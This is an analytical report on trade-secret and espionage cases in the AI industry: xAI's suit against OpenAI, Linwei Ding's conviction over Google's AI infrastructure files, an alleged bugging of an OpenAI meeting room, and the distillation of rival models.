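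On 13 July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The same day OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. To win it, OpenAI must show that xAI brought the claim in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the claim was weak. Lin's rulings concern what xAI alleged, so they do not establish whether Li gave the presentation or what he said in it.

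### When hiring becomes taking

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Many American states enforce reasonable ones, but California has treated almost all of them as void since the nineteenth century. An AI company there can require its engineers to keep its secrets but can't bar them from the industry for a year while those secrets become outdated.

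Employers elsewhere have sometimes obtained a similar result through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. It holds that some employees know so much about their old company's plans that they could not do a similar job for a competitor without using that knowledge, even if they meant to keep it secret. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* and upheld an order that barred a former PepsiCo manager for several months from taking up a job at Quaker, which sold competing drinks.

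A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002 in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.*, a case about a sales executive who had moved between two lock makers. The court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete agreement, which the employee had never signed and the state would not enforce. Federal courts in California follow the same approach. Tishler explains that a plaintiff there must show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret, however likely future use seems.

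This protected most of the people OpenAI hired from xAI. For several of them, xAI alleged little more than that they knew its secrets and changed jobs. In Illinois, where PepsiCo sued, xAI might have had a better argument for keeping some of them out of very similar jobs. It would still have struggled to hold OpenAI liable for damages, because predicting that someone will disclose a secret does not prove that the new employer has used it.

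An earlier case shows what xAI's claim lacked. Seven months before the first xAI ruling, the same judge let the logistics company Flexport proceed with a claim against Freightmate AI, a start-up where a former Flexport employee worked. Flexport alleged that the employee still had its secrets while working at the start-up, that Freightmate had developed products at an "incredible" speed, and that one product worked like the allegedly stolen code. OpenAI cited the case to show how much less xAI had alleged. Flexport had not yet proved its allegations, but the ruling allowed it to seek evidence.

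WeRide got further in a 2019 lawsuit. Its former chief executive and another senior employee had allegedly copied its self-driving software and set up a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would have been useful. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial.

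Evidence of this kind is harder to find in a language model. Frontier developers release new capabilities all the time, and even their engineers cannot fully explain how training produced them. If OpenAI's next model had reasoned much better than the last, xAI could not have told from outside whether xAI's methods were responsible. Any proof would have been in OpenAI's code and internal messages, which xAI could not demand until its complaint survived a motion to dismiss.

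In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over designs for consumer devices, in a case that may test the other side of Lin's distinction. The Next Web reports that Apple accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, of telling Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews. Another former Apple engineer allegedly kept his work laptop and used it to download confidential documents after joining OpenAI. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. If Apple can support its account, it will, unlike xAI, have evidence that a senior OpenAI executive asked for the material.

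### Pay in the contest for researchers

xAI treated the "substantial compensation" that OpenAI offered Li and Fraiture as a sign that it was paying them to steal. OpenAI replied that AI researchers were expensive everywhere and that xAI itself had offered both men millions of dollars in cash and shares. It added that xAI had not even alleged that the offers exceeded what the two engineers would be worth without any stolen secrets.

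Reliable pay figures are scarce because companies rarely publish individual contracts and much of the pay is in shares, whose value may change. Li's unusually well-documented share sales brought him about $7 million after 17 months at xAI, though xAI's rising value may account for much of that. The estimated average of $30 million for each person Google hired from Windsurf is less certain.

The most famous figure has even weaker support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how widely Meta made them.

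Even at the lower figures, a large salary is poor evidence of a bribe. If several companies will pay millions for an engineer's skill and judgement, a generous offer does not show that the company making it also wants a rival's files. But pay this high may tempt a candidate to bring something impressive to an interview, even if nobody asked for it.

### Does mobility spread knowledge or reward theft?

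When engineers change jobs freely, useful methods spread and companies waste less money repeating each other's mistakes. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology industry around Boston. The two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove this. Michigan is a better test because it began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, and researchers later found that its inventors changed jobs less often. This supports the claim that enforcing non-competes reduces mobility, but it is weaker evidence on whether mobility produces more inventions.

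xAI has benefited from the same freedom. OpenAI noted that xAI's founders included people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A rule that stopped engineers from taking their experience to a competitor might have prevented xAI from reaching the frontier so quickly, or from existing at all.

The drawback is that a developer may pay for years of failed experiments and then lose the lessons to a competitor that hires one researcher. In theory this should discourage investment, but the effect can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all spent billions of dollars on research while employing people in California.

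Copying files is different, because a departing engineer can use everything that counts as personal skill without breaking a duty of secrecy. California law lets the old employer sue an engineer who copies files, as xAI did, and a court can act within days. If xAI's account of Li is true, he lost his new job and faced a serious lawsuit, while OpenAI gained neither his services nor, on the public evidence, the code. By that account, xAI caught the copying only because its software had kept a record.

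The rules work less well when a recruit keeps the files hidden and starts the job. The new employer has good reason not to ask questions, since knowing about the files could make it liable, and the old employer may never learn enough from outside to survive a motion to dismiss. Lin said a company should investigate before it sues. This protects employers from expensive searches for evidence that may not exist, but also favours a company that uses a secret quietly. Courts could reduce the problem by allowing a limited forensic search when there is strong evidence that a recruit copied files, without opening all of the new employer's research to a competitor.

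Companies can also do more themselves. Counihan and colleagues advise them to have recruits certify that they hold no confidential material from a previous employer, and OpenAI says it requires new staff to agree not to bring or use any. Such promises are easy to make, however, and Li signed a similar one when he left xAI. Counihan and colleagues also advise companies to give employees access only to what their jobs require. This would probably have helped xAI more, because Li had access to all of its technology.

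## Linwei Ding: Google's AI designs and two Chinese companies

xAI sued its former engineer in a civil court. When Google found that one of its own engineers had copied confidential files, the FBI investigated and federal prosecutors charged him. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had joined Google in 2019, of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand.

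### What the files described

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and much of the difficulty is connecting them and keeping them all busy. Google uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three cover TPUs: the chip's internal specifications, the design of the machines that hold it, and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers, and its software. No category includes a model's weights. A reader of the files would have learned how Google builds the computers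 that train its Gemini models, but would still have had to build such a computer and train a model on it.

Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They asked the jury to treat only 105 of those documents as trade secrets. The more than 2,000 pages cited in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* are probably this smaller set.

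### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding's uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, according to the indictment. Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed him about a job. Rongshu, a young company that planned to make software to speed up machine learning on GPUs, offered to make him chief technology officer on 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, with a bonus and shares. From late October 2022, Ding spent five months in China, where he met investors to raise money for Rongshu.

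By the end of May 2023, Ding was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors told the jury that he founded it with Rongshu's chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to Ding's work at Google. It joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of its shares in return for investment.

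Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing on 24 November 2023. According to The Wire China, he claimed on one slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Five days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that cited the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding never told Google about either company, although his contract barred him from outside work that conflicted with its business.

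### How Google found out

Google ran software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Prosecutors said Ding got around it for almost a year by pasting material into the Notes application on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDF files and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account.

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement, dated 8 December, that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier, which Google had not yet found. Later that month he downloaded those earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

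Google learned of the Beijing pitch around 29 December. It cut off Ding's access, searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague, a former intern of his, said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

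xAI noticed Li's alleged copying after 17 days, while Google took 19 months to discover Ding's. Its logs held the evidence throughout, but nobody examined them closely until Ding had advertised his new company from a stage. An engineer who kept quieter might have left with everything.

### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025, they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

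At the trial, which opened on 12 January 2026, prosecutors described Ding as an engineer who wanted a bigger career than his ability could give him. They argued that the uploads fitted the history of his start-ups because he took more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. Their expert witnesses testified that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

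Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed every part of the legal test for a trade secret, a defence that did not depend on his conduct as an employee. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They said the technology wasn't secret because Google had already published much of it in patents. They also said the documents were worth little on their own, because the value came from the billions of dollars that Google had spent on data centres.

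The defence's evidence on how Google protected the documents was more awkward for the prosecution. The indictment alleged that only staff whose jobs related to these secrets could see them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a picture of a cartoon "Confidential". But the law requires only reasonable measures, which can fall well short of good security, and a secret does not lose its legal protection when a company shares it with staff who have promised to keep it. Google guarded its buildings, required two-factor authentication and bound every employee to secrecy by contract.

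The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June Chhabria rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Later that month Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge's finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets.

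### The missing link to the Chinese state

For the theft counts, it was enough that Ding intended to benefit Zhisuan, but for the espionage counts prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

Before the trial, Ding argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft and the thief to disclose the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments, Courthouse News reported, so prosecutors could win without showing that the Chinese government had known about the files. But in April 2025 he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country. In June he let the espionage counts go ahead but called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

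The jury heard evidence connecting Ding's plans to the Chinese state. In presentations to investors, Ding had cited national policies that encourage AI development. In late 2023 he had applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, one of the schemes through which China attracts researchers from abroad. In his application, he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips. The indictment cited a Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 about selling services to government agencies and universities.

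The references to policy prove little, since any founder might tell investors that the government favours the industry. The talent application and the plans with state-controlled entities are better evidence of Ding's interest in working with the state because they involve it directly. But they came too late, between September and December 2023, after the thefts in the indictment had ended in April.

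To close this gap, prosecutors told Chhabria that a jury could reasonably infer Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting the state, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was a theft. Ding's lawyer agreed, and said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

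On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that no evidence at trial indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government or that Ding intended to give it the secrets, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). At most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the ruling shows how timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of economic espionage.

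The timing problem is hard to answer, because a plan Ding formed in the autumn can't have been his motive for copying files in the spring. The distinction between benefiting a government and making money from it is more open to dispute, because a state body that buys a supercomputer presumably gains from having one, and a seller knows this. If prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft, Chhabria would have had to deal with that argument directly.

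Someone who plans to get rich can still be convicted of economic espionage. In New York, a federal jury convicted Ji Wang, an expert on fibre lasers who had stolen defence research from his employer and wanted to start a business in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. A clear link to the state does not guarantee a conviction, however. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how prosecutors permanently dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, in July 2026.

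### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors can appeal against the acquittal, but they would have to convince a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence.

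The government has since acted against the Chinese businesses without having to prove any benefit to the Chinese state. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities tied to MiraclePlus: its management company, two of its investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government accuses the five of taking part in or supporting the theft, but MiraclePlus was not a defendant in Ding's case, and his conviction does not establish that it knew about the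 files.

### What Google lost

The jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. Such a conviction does not require an actual loss, so the verdict did not establish that Google suffered commercially. Google also kept its own copies of the designs and could go on using them.

Prosecutors said the files would have let Ding undercut more than a decade of work and millions of dollars of investment. Their experts testified about how much design work a reader of the files could skip. This testimony showed how the files could help a competitor, but not that a competitor had used them. Ding's lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors did not need to prove that he had done any of these things, and the public record of the case contains no sign that Zhisuan built anything from the documents or that another company received them.

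The FBI seized Ding's devices before he could fly to Beijing and searched his cloud accounts a week later. That probably limited the damage, but someone could have copied the files before then. The first files had been in his personal account since May 2022, and he had since spent months in China.

The $190,000 restitution is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth. American courts can include a victim's expenses in helping the prosecution, and the sum is tiny compared with the cost of developing an AI supercomputer. The secrets' value to whoever took them would also have depended on what else that company had. Zhisuan could not have made TPUs from the specifications without a factory willing to produce them. Google's methods for connecting GPUs would have been easier to use, since other companies can buy GPUs. A start-up that promised investors a cluster of tens of thousands of chips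 clearly needed such methods.

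## The recording device at OpenAI

Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who worked for OpenAI, with trying to use a hidden microphone to record conversations in a room where the company's executives meet. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Vince Chhabria, the judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage, is due to try the case in January 2027.

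### How OpenAI found the device

Alfozan joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The television was in a room where executives discussed research, product plans and possible deals, and briefed government officials and business partners. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and encrypted its contents.

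ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who planted it. OpenAI removed the recorder, and on 5 October a hidden camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Prosecutors say he left a bag in another room that day, and security staff found his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder inside. OpenAI fired him shortly before the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

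Prosecutors also rely on questions that Alfozan allegedly typed into two AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the complaint and press coverage, reports that between 17 August and 16 September he allegedly asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and their calendars, and where OpenAI's leaders and outside partners usually met. In late September someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build, install, hide and remotely control a recorder. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan because the account shared several identifiers with his own.

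Some of the prompts, from 27 and 28 September, allegedly included the unique network address of the recorder that OpenAI found on 30 September. If so, they are much stronger evidence than prompts about recorders in general, because whoever typed them had probably handled that device. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, said the defence would investigate "who was responsible", so it may argue that somebody else was. He also said the electronics agents found at Alfozan's home were for household projects, including a smart litter box.

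### A single charge

Alfozan faces one count of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the offence includes trying, prosecutors do not have to show that the recorder captured anything. In October the authorities said they did not know what was on it because it was encrypted. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret or that Alfozan meant to help a foreign government, which they failed to prove against Ding.

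The law protects conversations whose speakers can reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting them. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to use the room, while Pernik called it "an open room where anybody could work in". Pernik's description could explain why cameras filmed Alfozan near the room, but it is a weaker answer to the charge, because people meeting privately in an unlocked room still don't expect a microphone behind the television.

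Prosecutors have said they may bring more charges. They later reported that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens that had captured OpenAI meetings or conversations during September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). They said many contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

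The recordings could be serious evidence, but it matters how Alfozan made them. The device was behind the television only from about 28 September, so it cannot have made any recordings from earlier in the month. Alfozan may have attended some of the recorded meetings himself. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, although California usually requires everyone's consent. A charge of trade secret theft would also require proof that he meant to benefit someone other than OpenAI.

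OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about its most valuable files, but a microphone would capture other information, such as unreleased results, plans and opinions about which research to pursue. The company also made the statement weeks before the reports of audio files on his computer.

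### Saudi contacts and paid travel

The charge does not mention a foreign government. Prosecutors raised Alfozan's Saudi connections mainly to persuade Alex Tse, a magistrate judge, that Alfozan would flee if released. But when the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats".

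According to prosecutors, Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" this person wrote in May. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning that he agreed, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. He had also worked for a Saudi venture capital firm and advised Saudi companies. These contacts might have given him a reason to collect secrets, but the messages made public are about a job and contain no request for information from OpenAI.

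Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their newborn son for 12 October. His lawyers said he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation so the family could spend his paternity leave there, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November. The booking date helps him less than it seems to, because his alleged questions about meeting rooms began on 17 August, though a long visit home after a birth is ordinary.

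His wife and son left the day after his arrest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for their first replacement tickets and that, when that flight was cancelled, a Saudi military official booked them on another, in business class to Qatar. The defence replied that the official was married to the wife's sister and had booked the flight in a personal capacity, and that the wife had to leave to renew her visa and planned to return. Prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing.

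The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay Alfozan's entire bond. Tse said this seemed like "a blank check", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), and on 19 October he ordered Alfozan held in jail. A bond deters flight because the defendant, or someone the defendant cares about, will lose money if the defendant runs. A government that wanted Alfozan home might gladly pay, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. The offer was a good reason to refuse that bond, but it does not show that Alfozan worked for the Saudi government, since consulates often help citizens in trouble.

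American prosecutors have had trouble with such a departure before. The US Department of Justice's 2019 *Criminal Complaint* accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man of acting as agents of the Saudi government without notifying the attorney general. Alzabarah had flown to Saudi Arabia in 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. The foreign-agent offence does not require a trade secret, so it could suit a case about recorded conversations, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with it.

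In Ding's case, the dealings with the Chinese state shown in the evidence took place too late to explain the thefts. Alfozan's alleged contact with the royal family began long before anyone planted the recorder, so prosecutors would not have that problem if they charged him with espionage. They would still need evidence that he made the recordings for someone in Saudi Arabia.

### Release on bond

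Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. On 17 November, Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 after the defence asked for a speedy trial, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Chhabria was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. Prosecutors objected to the defence's plan to use Anthropic's Claude to review the evidence.

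The defence then asked Tse to reconsider bail, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, and that Alfozan still had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". They had also said the recordings might contain trade secrets. That could be true even if they had found no new evidence of theft, since possessing a recording is not enough to prove theft.

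On 24 November Tse approved a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. He was deciding whether Alfozan could safely wait for trial at home, and his remark does not establish that there was no spying. Alfozan's lawyer expected him to leave jail the next day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reported that Alfozan must live at home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

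### Guarding staff and offices

Companies have started to protect their staff and offices in ways that resemble government counter-espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The company keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area with its own access rules. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

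Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to look for risks among its employees. It says it vets staff strictly, limits their access and monitors for insider threats. It also warns in its prospectus of job applicants with false identities. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission. These measures protect conversations and people, while the companies guard model weights mostly with technical controls.

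OpenAI's precautions did not keep the recorder out. Someone planted it about a year after Mahairas started his job, and turnstiles do little to stop an employee with a badge. Vetting might not have helped either, since Alfozan had attended MIT and Berkeley and spent a decade at Bay Area technology companies, including Meta. A check might have turned up his work for the Saudi firm, but an outside job would only have been a reason to ask questions.

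Simpler precautions might have worked better, such as locking executives' meeting rooms, searching them regularly and disabling unused USB ports. OpenAI could also have stopped its workplace tool from showing ordinary employees where its leaders met. OpenAI found the recorder in about two days, much faster than xAI noticed Li's alleged copying or Google discovered Ding's. But if Alfozan secretly recorded other meetings throughout September, OpenAI missed those recordings for weeks.

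The companies may be doing this work partly because they cannot rely on the government to do it. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their experience makes the warning worth taking seriously, but it does not show how many attempts succeed. A company watching only for Chinese spies would also have had no reason to notice Alfozan.

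Some spies approach people outside the companies, who are not protected by office security. In October the security firm Proofpoint reported that a hacking group it calls TA419 and links to China had impersonated American AI insiders. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that in February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as two former government officials and invited experts to join a fake policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, they sent malicious files or tried to obtain passwords.

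Proofpoint based the link to China on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, mostly specialists in AI policy, and Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. Hackers can still use an email account to get into a developer if the account's owner corresponds with the developer's staff. The best defence is to confirm an unexpected request through a phone number or address that the recipient already has.

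### Suspicion and silence

Tighter security is harder to justify when it mainly affects foreign-born employees, because American AI depends heavily on them. MacroPolo, an American research group, estimated that in 2022 about as many of the leading AI researchers at US institutions came from China as from the United States, based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees. A company that drove these people away could lose more knowledge than a spy would take, and some of them would take their skills to a competitor abroad.

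The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, is a warning. The department ended it after critics said it had encouraged suspicion of scientists with Chinese backgrounds. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that many were afraid and had considered leaving the country. Chhabria expressed similar unease about the espionage charges against Ding.

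Companies have reason to consider foreign ties, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or offer rewards that an American competitor cannot. But nationality is a poor way to find spies, because spies are rare. If one in 10,000 engineers from a country were spying for it, a company that distrusted all of them would wrong 9,999 people for each spy it found. It would also miss people like Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

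Looking at employees' conduct is more useful. Google caught Ding through his uploads, and OpenAI traced a device. A company can apply the same rules to everyone, ask all employees to declare outside work, and investigate unusual copying or visits to restricted rooms. The company can also make it safe for employees to report pressure from a foreign government, which they are unlikely to do if they expect to lose their jobs.

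Restricting conversation also slows research, because researchers often solve problems by hearing what a neighbouring team has tried. A company that separates its teams will repeat more of its own failures. Having executives discuss a deal privately slows research much less than preventing engineers from asking each other about a failed experiment. It makes sense to restrict meetings about strategy first, and to limit technical discussions only where a leak would do unusual harm.

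Monitoring can also discourage employees from raising safety concerns. Software that looks for spies may flag a researcher who contacts a regulator or a journalist. In the month of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI was defending its dismissal of three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers denied wrongdoing, and no public evidence connects the two cases. A company that watches its staff more closely needs to give them a protected way to report dangers, preferably to someone outside the security team.

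## Copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through their answers

An AI developer has to send its models' answers to paying customers. A rival that collects enough of these answers can train its own model to give similar ones, without recruiting an insider or breaking into a server. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three American government agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models in this way on a huge scale.

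Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that large AI companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own best models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distil those companies' models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its owner's terms, often through false accounts.

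### How one model learns from another

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Distillation adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

Suppose that after some text x about April weather, the teacher gives "mild" a probability of 0.6, "wet" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Anyone who can see both lists can measure the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

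KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y | x) × log [T(y | x) / S(y | x)]

T(y | x) is the probability that the teacher gives to token y after text x, S(y | x) is the student's probability for the same token, and Σ sums over every possible token. The divergence is zero if the lists match and positive if they don't. Here it is about 0.04, using natural logarithms. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average divergence over many texts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" originally meant this kind of matching, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015.

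A customer of Claude or GPT normally sees only the text, without the full list of probabilities behind it. The copier therefore collects a large number of tokens, N, that the teacher actually wrote, and makes them as probable as possible under the student. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising this loss:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log S(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Each yᵢ is a token that the teacher generated after text xᵢ. The loss is large wherever the student gave that token a low probability.

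To see why this approximates the divergence, split the logarithm of the ratio into two parts:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y | x) log T(y | x) − Σ T(y | x) log S(y | x)

The part before the minus sign contains only the teacher's probabilities, so changing the student cannot affect it. The rest is the average of −log S over tokens that appear as often as the teacher writes them. A copier who collects the teacher's answers gets tokens at those frequencies, so with enough answers the text-only loss approaches this average. In the weather example the average is 0.94. Of that, 0.90 comes from the variety in the teacher's answers, and training can remove only the other 0.04, which is the divergence.

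However, the copier needs many more examples, because each answer shows only a single word and not all three probabilities on the teacher's list. Even after 100 answers to the same prompt, an estimate of the 0.6 would typically be off by about five percentage points. Copiers usually ask many different questions instead of repeating one that often, and they rely on the student to generalise between similar questions. The answers they get have also been through any filtering the developer applies, so the student learns to imitate the service the developer sells and not the raw model.

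### Reasoning traces and the work of agents

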